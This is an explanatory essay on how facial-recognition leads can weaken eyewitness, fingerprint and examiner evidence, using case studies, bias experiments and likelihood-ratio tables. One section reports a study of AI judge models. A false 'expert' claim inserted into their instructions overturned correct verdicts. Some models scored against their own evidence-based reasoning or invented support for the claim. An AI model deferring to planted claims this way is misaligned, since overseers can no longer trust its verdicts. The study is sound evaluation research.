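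A teacher was filming a fight outside a Detroit school when someone snatched his phone and threw it to the ground. The teacher named a former student, Terry, as the culprit. According to Inquest, after a face search pointed to Michael Oliver, police dropped the Terry lead without interviewing any students. They then showed the teacher a lineup that included Oliver, and he chose Oliver.

This witness had seen the culprit in person, so he could add evidence of his own, and he did so when he named Terry before any software was involved. His later choice of Oliver contradicted that, and somebody else had selected Oliver for him to consider. Oliver also had a narrower face than the culprit, a different hairstyle, and tattoos on his arms and above his left eyebrow that the culprit did not have. Prosecutors suggested that Oliver could have got the tattoos in the two months before his arrest, and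 the case went on for months before it collapsed.

The eyewitness in Christopher Gatlin's case, a security guard named Michael Feldman, had almost no memory of being attacked. Two men had beaten him at a train station near St. Louis and left him with a brain injury. A detective ran a face search on a blurry still of an attacker in a hood and surgical mask, and chose Gatlin from the results. Eight months after the attack, officers showed Feldman six photographs, although he had repeatedly told them that he remembered very little.

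The Post describes the meeting, which a body camera recorded. Feldman put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man. The officers did not accept this straight away, and Feldman brought Gatlin's picture back. When he mentioned that the attacker might have worn a hat, one detective told him to cover the tops of the heads with his hands and imagine a stocking cap. Feldman then picked Gatlin and looked up at the detective, who said "Okay!" and had him sign the photograph.

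Gatlin spent 16 months in jail. In February 2024 a judge watched the recording and threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. By then the lead detective had agreed in court that steering the witness was improper. Feldman's final choice reflected what the detectives already believed, so it should not have changed anyone's estimate of Gatlin's guilt. Feldman's first reaction, which had pointed away from Gatlin, was slightly better evidence.

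These cases came to light because they went wrong, so they can't show how often lineups lead to mistaken identifications. The Post's wider survey suggests that police often stop investigating early. Of 23 departments with detailed enough records, 15 arrested people after a face match without independent evidence of their guilt. In several cases, officers relied only on their own comparison of the faces or on a witness who looked at a photograph.

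### How much the witness's choice is worth

In *The effect of suspect-filler similarity on eyewitness identification decisions* (2013), Fitzgerald, Price and colleagues combined the results of many experiments and found that witnesses were far more likely to choose the suspect, guilty or innocent, when the fillers looked little like him. Fitzgerald's thesis, *Lineup Composition Effects on Eyewitness Identification* (2014), covers the same analysis and also compares moderately similar fillers with very similar ones. Witnesses chose innocent suspects less often when the fillers were very similar, while the effect on choices of guilty suspects was small and statistically insignificant.

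The more a lineup makes the suspect stand out, whether guilty or innocent, the weaker a witness's choice is as evidence of guilt. In *Unfair Lineups Don't Just Make Witnesses Choose More Often*, Colloff, Wade and Strange tested this on 8,925 people, using suspects with distinctive features. Some people saw one of three kinds of fair lineup, while others saw a lineup in which nothing was done to stop the suspect from standing out. People who saw the unfair lineups chose the suspect more often and were worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. A look-alike stands out for a different reason, by resembling the culprit more than the fillers do, so the size of the effect might well differ.

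This rough calculation assumes that a witness has a 50% chance of picking somebody when the culprit is missing, based on the rate of mistaken identifications in laboratory studies given in Fitzgerald's 2026 slides. In a fair lineup of six, an innocent suspect would get one-sixth of those picks, which gives him about an 8% chance of being chosen. If only he and one filler fit the description, he would get half the picks, and his chance would rise to 25%. If he is by far the best likeness, he might get four-fifths, which would make it 40%. The table also assumes that a guilty suspect who stands out is chosen more often, and that the lead had a 20% chance of being right.

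| | Fair lineup | Only one filler fits | Suspect is clearly the best likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness picks a guilty suspect | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Witness picks an innocent suspect | 8% | 25% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of the choice | 6 | 2.4 | 1.75 |
| Chance of guilt if the witness picks the suspect | 60% | 38% | 30% |
| Chance of guilt if the witness does not | 12% | 12% | 11% |

In every column, the detective sees the same result: a witness picked the suspect and may have been quite sure. As with the earlier test that raised the chance of guilt to 80% or only to 33%, the same result can be strong or weak support, here depending on whether it came from the fair lineup or the last one. A witness who passes over the suspect is about equally informative in all three lineups. Feldman's discard pile and the teacher's first answer therefore deserved more attention, although Feldman's poor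 memory limits how informative his is.

Witnesses in real lineups may do better or worse than these figures suggest. In a 2020 review by Wells and others of 6,734 lineups from actual investigations, 24% of witnesses chose a filler. The police could recognize those mistakes because they knew the fillers were innocent, but when a witness chose an innocent suspect, nobody could tell at the time that it was a mistake.

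The calculation also depends on how likely the suspect was to be guilty before the lineup. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects*, most experiments include a guilty suspect in half of their lineups, but the proportion in police lineups probably varies widely from place to place. With a fair lineup and a starting chance of 50%, a witness choosing the suspect raises the chance of guilt to 86%. If the starting chance is 1%, as it might be for a name taken from a long candidate list, the same choice raises it to only 6%.

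*Eyewitness identification* (Wells, Yang and Smalarz, 2015) used data from a large number of published experiments to calculate how much the starting chance would have to change to match the benefit of a better lineup procedure, such as clearer instructions or more suitable fillers. Quite modest changes were enough. For instance, if a lineup has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the starting chance is 20%, the witness's choice raises it to 50%. Improving the lineup until its ratio is 6 would make that 60%, while keeping the same lineup and starting from 30% would make it 63%. Police partly control the starting chance, since they decide how much evidence they want before showing anyone a lineup.

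### When several witnesses agree

After an armed robbery at a phone repair shop, New Jersey's intelligence centre found no match for the robber's picture and offered to try again if the detectives sent a better one. The detectives instead sent the raw video to the New York police, who extracted their own stills and found Francisco Arteaga's booking photograph. Two employees then picked Arteaga out of separate lineups.

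The appeal court ruled that he was entitled to information about the search because it might help a jury decide whether there was reasonable doubt. The court also held, as Rouse notes, that the reason police suspected someone is not relevant to whether a lineup was unduly suggestive. It is hard to see how both points fit with the court's own remark about arrays built around a mistaken match. If the search put a look-alike in the lineup, the reason he was there made the lineup misleading.

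Arteaga never got most of the records, because the New Jersey court could not compel New York to produce them. After almost four years in jail awaiting trial, he pleaded guilty, despite having an alibi. Nobody has established that the match was wrong. The question is how much the second employee's choice should have added to the first.

Two witnesses might pick the same suspect because he is guilty or because he closely resembles the culprit. Suppose that half of the innocent people whom searches produce are near-doubles, and a witness would pick them 70% of the time, as often as the culprit himself. A witness would pick the other half only 10% of the time. The average for innocent people is 40%, as in the last column of the table, so the first witness's choice raises the chance of guilt from 20% to 30%. But near-doubles make up seven in eight of the innocent people the first witness would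 pick, so a second witness would pick 62.5% of those innocent people. The second choice therefore has a likelihood ratio of 70/62.5, or 1.12, and raises the chance of guilt only to 33%. A court that treated the second choice as independent of the first would use a ratio of 1.75 and arrive at 43%.

Something like this happened to Thomas Haynesworth, an innocent man whose case Fitzgerald uses to illustrate leads based on appearance. A crime victim saw him in the street and accused him. Four more victims then picked him out of police lineups.

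### Evidence before the lineup

Wells and five other eyewitness researchers recommended in 2020 that police have evidence-based grounds for suspecting somebody of the particular crime before putting that person in a lineup. The ACLU cites this recommendation along with a similar principle from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model rules. Detroit has since adopted a version under which a face match alone is not sufficient grounds. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes standards for comparing faces, proposed a weaker rule in draft guidance in 2026, advising police not to rely *solely* on an eyewitness to corroborate a lead.

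The order in which police collect evidence can matter. If they always obtained a payment record and ran a lineup, and neither affected the other, the likelihood ratios would multiply to the same total in either order. In practice, police may stop collecting evidence once a witness has chosen somebody. A witness who has studied a suspect's photograph may also remember that face later, so police can't retest the witness's original memory if they find better fillers.

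Checking first also keeps most innocent people out of the lineup. Suppose police have leads on 100 people, 20 of them guilty. If all 100 go into lineups like those in the last column of the table, witnesses pick 14 of the guilty and 32 of the innocent, so a person they pick is 30% likely to be guilty. If police first check a record unrelated to appearance, and it incriminates 80% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent, only 16 guilty and 4 innocent people go into lineups. Witnesses then pick about 11 of the guilty and one or two of the innocent, so a person they pick is 88% likely to be guilty.

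Police lose some correct identifications this way, about three of the 14 in this example. Where a witness is the only source of evidence, police may have no case. Most of the improvement comes from the record, which would have raised the chance of guilt to 80% even without a lineup.

Police could improve the lineup by taking fillers from the same face-search candidate list as the suspect, like the controls suggested earlier for analysts. But even a witness with a good memory might then be unable to pick out a guilty suspect. Rouse cites a study in which fillers from a large database resembled the suspect so closely that witnesses identified the culprit less often. Detroit forbids fillers who look that much like the suspect, and specifically mentions images from face searches. Finding fillers who are similar enough but not too similar is hard when the officer has only a poor picture and a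 description of the culprit.

### What a witness can still add

An eyewitness can still be useful after a face match. The software works from one picture, but a witness may have heard the culprit speak, watched him walk or seen him without the hat he wore in the picture. There is no particular reason to expect a look-alike to share features that the search could not use.

For example, a witness might tell police before seeing any photographs that the robber had a gap between his front teeth, even though his mouth was closed in the probe image. If one person in 20 has such a gap and the witness is right about it 80% of the time, finding one in the suspect has a likelihood ratio of about 16. That would raise a 20% chance of guilt to 80%, far more than the same witness's choice from a bad lineup would. The witness has to mention the gap first, because someone who has seen a photograph of the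 suspect smiling may remember the teeth from the photograph.

A lineup of faces makes poor use of what a witness knows about a person's height and build. The man who accused Woodruff had described his passenger as slim and about 5 feet 4 inches tall, and nobody can check either detail against a face. Comparing his description with Woodruff in person would have used information the software did not have.

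Witnesses can also catch errors unrelated to resemblance. Police in Miami arrested Jason Vernau in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque for $36,000. The software had correctly identified him from the bank's video, but the bank had sent the police a clip of the wrong customer. Vernau had been there the same day to cash a legitimate cheque for $1,500. A cashier who remembered the fraud might have said he was not the man, even though comparing his face with the video would have confirmed the match.

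Someone who already knew the culprit can add still more. People recognise faces they know well even in poor pictures and from odd angles, but they do much worse with strangers. If a neighbour sees the surveillance video and names a man before hearing about any match, her answer draws on years of seeing him, and she could have named anybody. If the software has separately found the same man, the agreement is good evidence, though the culprit might still be someone who looks like him. In Woodruff's case, the man in the stolen car seems to have known the culprit, and he called her by a different name.

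The value of an eyewitness's confirmation depends partly on whether the witness knows the culprit or only the suspect, and on how police ask. A face search led Maryland police to Alonzo Sawyer, who was innocent, and a probation officer who knew him then identified him as the man who had attacked a bus driver. According to the Post, police had pressured the probation officer, who took the statement back when Sawyer's wife confronted him in person.

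Even a witness who got a good look may not remember enough to tell two similar people apart. Richard Jones was in prison for robbery when other inmates told him he looked just like a man named Richard Amos. Rouse recounts that after Jones had been in prison for 17 years, a witness who had identified him saw photographs of the two men side by side and could not tell which was which.

### Measuring the difference

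Most lineup experiments don't choose innocent suspects the way a face search would. *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification*, which compared witnesses with a face-recognition system, comes closest among recent ones. It used as innocent suspects the faces that volunteers rated most similar to each culprit, but their average ratings ran only from about 17 to 35 on a scale from 0 to 100. A search of millions of photographs should find much closer likenesses, so the error rates from such an experiment are probably too low for look-alikes.

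A better test would start with staged crimes, filmed with a poor camera while witnesses watched in person. The researchers would search a large police database for each culprit, after removing his own photographs in half of the cases, and let a trained analyst choose the suspect. They would randomly assign witnesses to view a lineup with either that suspect or one whom police might have found in an unrelated way, such as through a fingerprint. Officers would pick the fillers as they normally do. The researchers could then calculate the likelihood ratio of a witness's choice for each kind of lead. The difference between the two ratios would show how much the suspect's resemblance to the culprit reduces the weight of the witness's choice.

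A third group should see only the video, as the contractor in the Williams case did. If people who had been at the scene were no better than this group at rejecting look-alikes, being there would have added nothing that a lineup can measure. Some witnesses should already know the culprit, and everyone should write a description before seeing a photograph, so that the researchers can compare how useful descriptions and lineup choices are.

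Such a study would have to be large, but not impossibly large. For a University of Bristol thesis, *Is eyewitness memory better when a Face Recognition System selects the lineup*, 3,000 people watched a mock crime and then tried to identify the culprit from lineups composed either by people or with software. Some of the material for a smaller study already exists in the *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, which contains crime videos, mugshots and the results of 9,453 identification trials. For each person, it lists the eight others who look most like them, based partly on how often witnesses confused the two. Researchers could use it to measure how quickly a witness's choice loses value as evidence as the innocent suspect's resemblance to the culprit increases, although a police database would contain closer lookalikes than any of these.

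## Whether people who know the lead read new evidence differently

Police may already have a fingerprint from the scene when a face search gives them a name. The lead can't change the print, but an examiner who has heard about the face match may see more similarity between that print and the suspect's. Researchers can isolate this effect by showing people the same prints or faces and changing only the accompanying information. If that information makes people more likely to declare a match with an innocent person's print or face, a declared match is weaker evidence, for a reason unrelated to how police chose the suspect.

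### Examiners who reversed their own decisions

In one of the first such experiments on working examiners, Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) tested five fingerprint experts with more than 85 years of combined experience. The experts had agreed to be tested at some unannounced time in the following year. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid bombing case. Each pair was actually one that the same expert had declared a match about five years earlier. Two other experienced examiners, who were not told this story, had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

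The experts had instructions to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One again called the pair a match, three now said the prints definitely did not match, and the fifth said there was too little information to decide.

The study tested only five experts, and the story they were told was about as strong as such a story can be. It also pushed them away from a match, whereas a lead pushes towards one. The same year, Dror and Charlton tried more ordinary information, telling examiners that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. According to Stewart and Kukucka, the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints. Examiners work with few standard criteria and don't always repeat their own decisions (*Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*), so what they were told may not explain all of those changes.

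The experiment on the order of candidate lists tested something closer to an AI lead. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, inserted 3,680 altered lists into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners, who had 55,200 comparisons to make. Some lists contained the matching print, which the researchers placed at or near the top or the bottom. The examiners' habit of favouring the top print, described earlier, led to false identifications even when the right print was further down. The position of the right print also affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive.

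The examiners had some reason to trust the order. Gibb and Riemen (2023) warn in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* that if 95% of a system's hits come first on the list, examiners may pay less attention to the other candidates or skip them. Dror and Wertheim (2011) report in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, which covers the same research, that the similarity scores of the matching prints had no such effect. So the software influenced these examiners mainly through which print it listed first.

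### A score or a criminal record beside a face

Stewart and Kukucka studied the same question in face searches, with 149 members of the public as the examiners. In each of two tasks, participants compared a surveillance picture from a real investigation with three candidates whom a face search had supposedly found. The researchers had actually picked the candidates from public photographs of similar-looking people, so all were presumably innocent.

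In one task, each candidate came with a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. In the other, one candidate had a record of similar crimes and was recently out on parole, one was in prison when the crime happened, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. These details were assigned to the faces at random. Participants rated each candidate's likeness to the culprit from 1 to 7, then chose one of the three or "none of them".

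| Detail attached to the face | Average likeness rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 35% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 32% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 34% |
| Record of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 23% |

The scores changed how similar the faces looked but not whom people chose. The change in apparent similarity could still matter in a real case, because a detective or a judge will read the examiner's report, which may describe how strong the likeness is.

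The criminal record had a smaller effect on the ratings but a large one on the choices. The percentages in the table leave out people who chose nobody. Among all 148 people who did that task, about 29% picked a candidate when he had the record, compared with an average of 14% when he had either of the other descriptions. Because every candidate was innocent, this rate is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and the record roughly doubled it. If the record made no difference to how often people recognised a guilty man, their choice would be about half as strong as evidence. The experiment didn't test this, because the culprit was never on the list.

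Twenty-two people identified a man even though he had been in prison at the time of the crime. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that they noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates. Participants generally read carelessly. Only 21 of the 149 passed the planned attention check, and the researchers kept the others in the sample. Paid examiners would presumably read more closely. On the other hand, the candidates didn't look very much like the culprits. A search of millions of photographs would produce closer matches, and people might rely more on the extra details when the choice is harder.

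The difference between scores and records is also hard to interpret, because all the faces with scores were white, all those with life histories were black, and most participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to compare, so that difficulty may explain the result as well as the type of information does.

Other kinds of incriminating information can have a similar effect. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2009 experiment by Charman, Gregory and Carlucci, in which mock investigators compared four suspects with a computer-made picture of the culprit. The investigators thought the picture looked most like the suspect two eyewitnesses had supposedly implicated, although the researchers had chosen that suspect at random.

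### An expert opinion that was wrong half the time

To find out how knowing a lead changes the likelihood ratio, researchers need cases where the right answer is yes and cases where it is no. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) used both in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*. They showed 195 people 36 short videos of men walking down a corridor. After each video, participants saw a photograph and had to say whether it showed the same man. Half the time it did, and half the time it showed a similar-looking stranger.

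Before the photograph appeared, participants read one of three statements: a "super-recogniser" (someone exceptionally good with faces) had said that the photograph matched, had said that it didn't, or had not seen it. The opinions were invented and wrong half the time, so ignoring them would not have made participants less accurate.

The paper gives the average number of correct answers out of six in each condition, from which the weight of a "yes" follows:

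| What participants read first | Said yes to the right man | Said yes to a stranger | Likelihood ratio of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert says it matches | 83.5% | 24.5% | 3.4 |
| Expert hasn't seen it | 82.3% | 21.3% | 3.9 |
| Expert says it doesn't match | 75.5% | 16.6% | 4.5 |

People followed the expert to some extent, so a yes was the weakest evidence when it agreed with him and the strongest when it contradicted him. But the effect was modest. If a suspect had a 20% chance of guilt beforehand, a yes from someone who knew the expert had found a match would raise it to 46%, compared with 49% for a yes from someone who had heard no opinion.

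Even that gap may be chance. Telling people that the faces matched, as a lead does, made no statistically significant difference to their accuracy compared with giving no opinion, although telling them that the faces did *not* match clearly changed it. With blurred video, people accepted 28.5% of strangers as matches after reading that the faces matched and 23.2% without an opinion, while with sharp video the figures were almost equal. People may rely more on others' opinions when they are unsure, but the experiment was too noisy to confirm this.

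The researchers found no sign that participants with better memories for faces were less suggestible. Only one of the 195 participants scored high enough on a standard test to count as a super-recogniser, so the result can't show how super-recognisers would behave.

Curley and colleagues built on an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann that used labels from a machine instead of a person. Participants compared pairs of faces that an algorithm had supposedly marked "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels swayed them even though the researchers had asked them to disregard the labels.

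### How much evidence counts as enough

Two examiners can be equally good at telling faces apart and still give different answers, because one needs to see more similarity than the other before saying "match". This required level of similarity is called the decision threshold. An examiner who lowers it catches more true matches but also accepts more false ones. Their overall accuracy may stay the same, so a laboratory that checks only accuracy can miss the change.

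*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) measured thresholds in 290 people solving word puzzles. Each puzzle showed 16 words, and participants had to judge whether a given theme was really present or misleading words only made it seem so. One group worked alone. Three groups got a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One of these got only the recommendation, another also got an explanation, and the third also got tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group got the tools but no recommendation.

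All five groups were about equally accurate. The three that saw a recommendation had lower thresholds than the people working alone, by about 0.2 to 0.34 on the standard scale, and the recommendation with an explanation lowered them most. People who explored without a recommendation had only slightly lower thresholds than those working alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They spent 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation. When people had both, exploring did not cancel out the recommendation's effect.

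The table below shows how a shift as large as 0.34 could affect a face comparison. The figures are invented and assume that the two examiners are equally good at telling faces apart. The last two rows start from a 20% chance that the lead is right.

| | Stricter examiner | More lenient examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts pairs showing one person | 72 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Accepts pairs showing two people | 18 of 100 | 28 of 100 |
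| Right answers | 154 of 200 | 154 of 200 |
| Likelihood ratio of "match" | 4 | 2.9 |
| Chance of guilt after "match" | 50% | 42% |
| Chance of guilt after "no match" | 8% | 6% |

The lenient examiner's "match" is weaker evidence than the other examiner's, and the lenient examiner's "no match" is slightly stronger. A court told only that both examiners are right 77% of the time can't know this.

Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but a lower threshold isn't always worse. People working alone on the puzzles were very cautious and presumably rejected many themes that were there. The shift is more worrying in a criminal case, because it moves the errors towards implicating innocent people without anyone deciding that more such errors are tolerable.

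Participants who knew more about this sort of puzzle were better at it, but their thresholds were no more resistant to the recommendation. Benk and Miller describe these participants as experts, but they were members of the public solving a word puzzle, with no suspect or victim. The experiment shows that a recommendation can change how much evidence people require, but not how far a face match would lower a trained examiner's threshold.

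### Checking an answer from an AI system

An examiner usually has one print or face to look at, but an investigator can gather more evidence, which should make the right answer easier to find. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI system was right most of the time but not always. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

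In the main study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They gave a probability for each answer, read the AI's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. They finished the research more confident in the AI's answer, even on questions where it was wrong. This also happened to those who could earn an extra $15 for every correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues think that participants became more confident whenever they found support for anything the AI had written. An explanation can contain several true statements and still reach a false conclusion, so someone who confirms the true ones may feel that the conclusion has passed a test. Similarly, confirming that a suspect in a shop theft lives nearby, owns a dark jacket and was off work that day does little to show that he is the thief if the same is true of many other people.

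The research was of some use, because participants moved further towards the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. Some wrong answers may also have looked right to anyone who searched online, whether or not they had seen the AI's answers. Ten people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers and got 73% right, about the same as those who had seen them, but ten people are too few to show how much of the error came from the AI.

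Agreement from somebody in that small group would still be worth more. If her mistakes had nothing to do with the AI's, her agreement would raise the chance that the AI was right from 75% to 89%. Somebody who adopts the AI's answer adds nothing, like the earlier fingerprint examiner who sided with the witness.

In an earlier study by the same team, 192 people questioned an AI system about four problems each. Half first read two AI-written arguments, one for each possible answer. Compared with the others, they moved less towards the system's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. Asking for the best case against a lead may therefore help most when the lead is mistaken, but it also takes time when the lead is correct.

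People can also be more likely to accept a lead when rejecting it takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse-gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports, a job close to an auditor's. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct any they rejected. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonuses for good work made no consistent difference. An auditor who has to write a page of reasons to clear a flagged invoice, but can confirm the flag with one click, has a similar incentive to agree with the software.

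### When the reviewer is also an AI system

Companies increasingly use one AI system, known as a judge, to check the work of another. The judge can run programs, query databases and open files, so it can check the results itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested in *Grounded but Not Immune* whether access to the evidence keeps a judge from being misled by a false claim about it.

The researchers used four AI models as judges, on tasks whose right answer an automatic test could establish. Each judge first reviewed the work three times without a hint, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a sentence to the judge's instructions saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to only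 skimming the work overturned about 10%.

In one case the job was to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the work 0.99 out of 1. After the expert's false claim, it confirmed all 200 rows again but lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the work. The two Claude models followed this pattern in 67% and 75% of their harmful changes. Their written reasoning reached the right conclusion from the evidence, but their final verdict followed the expert. The two other models more often stopped looking early or made up support for the claim. Three AI models sorted the failures into these types, and one of them was also a judge under test, so the exact shares are uncertain.

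The wording made a large difference. Stating that a fault was present had much more effect than asking the model to check for one. Confident claims had more effect than hesitant ones, and claims attributed to an expert had more than those attributed to another AI. If people react in the same way, a detective should ask an examiner "Do these match?" and leave out "The system found him." The AI models' errors are evidence about human examiners only by analogy, but they are direct evidence about what happens when an agency gives a second AI system the follow-up work along with the first system's result.

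One remedy is to tell the judge not to defer to earlier opinions. For one of the Claude models, this instruction cut the share of correct verdicts that the expert's claim overturned from 18% to 5%. But it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the claim corrected, in cases where the claim was true, from 30% to 12%. Another remedy, a second pass that threw out any failing verdict not based on a specific fault, kept nearly all the helpful corrections but left 16% of correct verdicts overturned.

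Brown and colleagues conclude that a judge should weigh earlier claims against the evidence rather than ignore them. That makes sense if the judge's verdict is final. But if someone later combines the verdict with the expert's opinion, a correction the judge made by deferring to the expert counts that opinion twice. In about a third of the helpful corrections, the claim instead led the judge to run a check it had skipped, and the check found something. Blinding a reviewer loses those discoveries. An agency could keep them by recording a blind verdict first, as in sequential unmasking, then revealing the claim and recording only what any new check finds.

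### Whether training protects examiners

Most participants in these experiments were amateurs, and the evidence on professionals is mixed. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which irrelevant information influenced experienced crime-scene investigators as much as it did students. A 2009 experiment on fingerprint verification found that specialists were biased too, but less than laypeople. Professional face examiners also tend to be more cautious about declaring a match. But many people who run face searches are not professionals in this sense. A 2023 US government report found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used the technology had completed training in it.

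In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did it again two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. They stayed closer to the AI's figure when its error resembled their own earlier one. Some of that is unavoidable, since anyone who repeats an old estimate will also be close to an AI that made a similar error. But the experts also gave more weight to the AI when it agreed with them and became more confident. A detective who already suspects somebody may likewise treat a face match as confirmation.

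Time pressure made the pathologists rely more on the AI overall, but the extra influence of an AI estimate that agreed with their own seemed to weaken. The researchers had expected the opposite.

None of these experiments tested trained face examiners with candidate lists that sometimes include the culprit, a test that Stewart and Kukucka say is needed. The lists should come from a real search of a large database, so that the innocent candidates are true look-alikes. Researchers would randomly assign examiners to learn the software's result, a candidate's record or neither. They would also include some of the untrained officers who do this work in practice.

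The important result would be how knowing the lead changes both error rates. Suppose examiners who don't know the lead accept 60% of guilty candidates and 10% of innocent ones, a likelihood ratio of 6. If knowing the lead raised those figures to 75% and 20%, the ratio would fall to 3.75, although examiners would catch more criminals. If it raised them to 70% and 11%, the ratio would be 6.4, and hiding the lead would be wasted effort. An experiment with only innocent candidates, like Stewart and Kukucka's, can't distinguish between these outcomes.

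### Which evidence leaves room for interpretation

Until somebody does that experiment, the best guide is how much the examiner has to interpret the evidence. Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which background information affected judgments of difficult fingerprints more than easy ones, distorted bite marks more than clear ones, and inconclusive lie-detector charts more than conclusive ones. A blurred face, a smudged print or a witness's description of how somebody walked should therefore lose the most weight when the person judging it knows the lead.

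The type of evidence is by itself a poor guide to how much its reading depends on judgement. A complete DNA profile from one person deserves DNA's reputation for objectivity. But Dror and Greg Hampikian found in 2011 that analysts formed different opinions of the same mixture of several people's DNA if they knew that one of the suspects had accepted a plea bargain. A sharp fingerprint with every ridge visible may leave less to judgement than that mixture did.

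A dated bank record leaves very little room for interpretation. If it shows a card payment at 14:05 in a shop 300 miles from the crime, an investigator who believes in the lead and one who has never heard of it will read the same time and place. The record can still be wrong, or somebody else may have used the card, but knowing about a face match doesn't make either problem worse.

Knowing the lead may still affect how someone interprets a payment. An investigator who thinks the suspect is guilty may decide that he lent his card to a friend to create an alibi, much as the FBI decided that Brandon Mayfield might have travelled under a false name. The date and amount of a £900 transfer to a supplier are definite, but whether an auditor sees it as an ordinary bill or a bribe may depend on whether the auditor knows that software has flagged the account. The record is still good evidence that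 the payment was made, but interpreting the payment as suspicious needs the same caution as identifying a blurred face.

People can misread even a clear record. The emissions figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment came from printed tables, yet people still accepted wrong figures when correcting them took extra work. Such errors weaken strong evidence more than weak evidence. The payment record in the earlier example became weaker evidence when the analyst wrongly reported a payment for 1% of the people who had none. A second reader who doesn't know the lead can check a date or an account number in a minute or two, which is far easier than finding another qualified examiner for a smudged print.

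## Whether investigators still look for evidence against the lead

A case can look much stronger than it is even when every record is accurate and examiners who didn't know about the lead interpreted the evidence correctly. This can happen because investigators choose which records to request and when to stop looking. If they believe the lead, they may search only for facts that fit the suspect's guilt and stop once they find one.

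### Looking where the answer should be yes

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed "even numbers that go up by two" and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12. Wason told them that these sets obeyed the rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. Every set that fitted their guess also obeyed the rule, so testing only those sets could not show them that the guess was wrong.

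The experiment became a standard illustration of confirmation bias, but in 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that it showed a specific limit of what they called "positive tests", which examine cases where the hypothesis predicts a yes. Such a test can expose a wrong guess, because the answer can still be no. Wason's participants heard only yeses because every set that fitted their guess also fitted the wider rule. If the rule had been "even numbers below ten", testing 8, 10, 12 would have exposed the mistake.

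When investigators are looking for something rare, a positive test can be the best way to find a mistake. Suppose ten of a town's 1,000 residents took part in a riot, and police have a list of ten names, five of them right. Checking somebody on the list exposes a mistake half the time, while checking somebody who isn't on it does so about once in 200 tries. So investigators can reasonably start from the suspect, provided the check could easily clear them.

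The search for Robert Dillon's number plates was a positive test. If he was the man in the restaurant, one of his two vehicles had probably been in the county, but no plate reader had recorded either. Asking whether he owned a black jacket would also have been a positive test, but many innocent men would have passed it.

A check can raise the chance of guilt only if a different result would have lowered it. Suppose each suspect in a group has a 20% chance of guilt, and a check is positive for 90% of guilty people and 40% of innocent ones. A positive result raises a suspect's chance of guilt to 36%, and a negative one lowers it to 4%. The two results are equally likely, so the average is still 20%. If the detective files only the positive results, the files contain no false statements, but a judge who doesn't know about the missing results will put half of the suspects at 36% and the other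 half at 20%, an average of 28%.

### Ten checks and one coincidence

An investigator with a suspect's phone, bank and travel records can run many checks. Suppose he runs ten, and each has a 10% chance of turning up something suspicious about an innocent person, such as a call to a known criminal. The chance that at least one does is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). If the file mentions only the suspicious result and not the other checks, that result will seem to have had only a 10% chance of happening to an innocent person.

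The table assumes that each check would turn up something for 30% of guilty people, that the results are otherwise unrelated, and that the lead had a 20% chance of being right.

| What happened | Likelihood ratio | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| The investigator ran one check, and it found something | 3 | 43% |
| He ran ten, and at least one found something | 1.5 | 27% |
| He ran ten, and exactly one found something | 0.3 | 7% |

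A judge who had the full results would see that they point towards innocence overall, because the nine checks that found nothing outweigh the one coincidence. If she saw only the coincidence, she would probably put the chance of guilt at 43%.

Stopping at the first check that finds something needn't distort the calculation. Under the likelihood principle, the investigator's plan for when to stop is irrelevant, so long as the file records the checks that found nothing. The chance of guilt is 43% if the first check finds something, but 14% if six checks find nothing before the seventh does.

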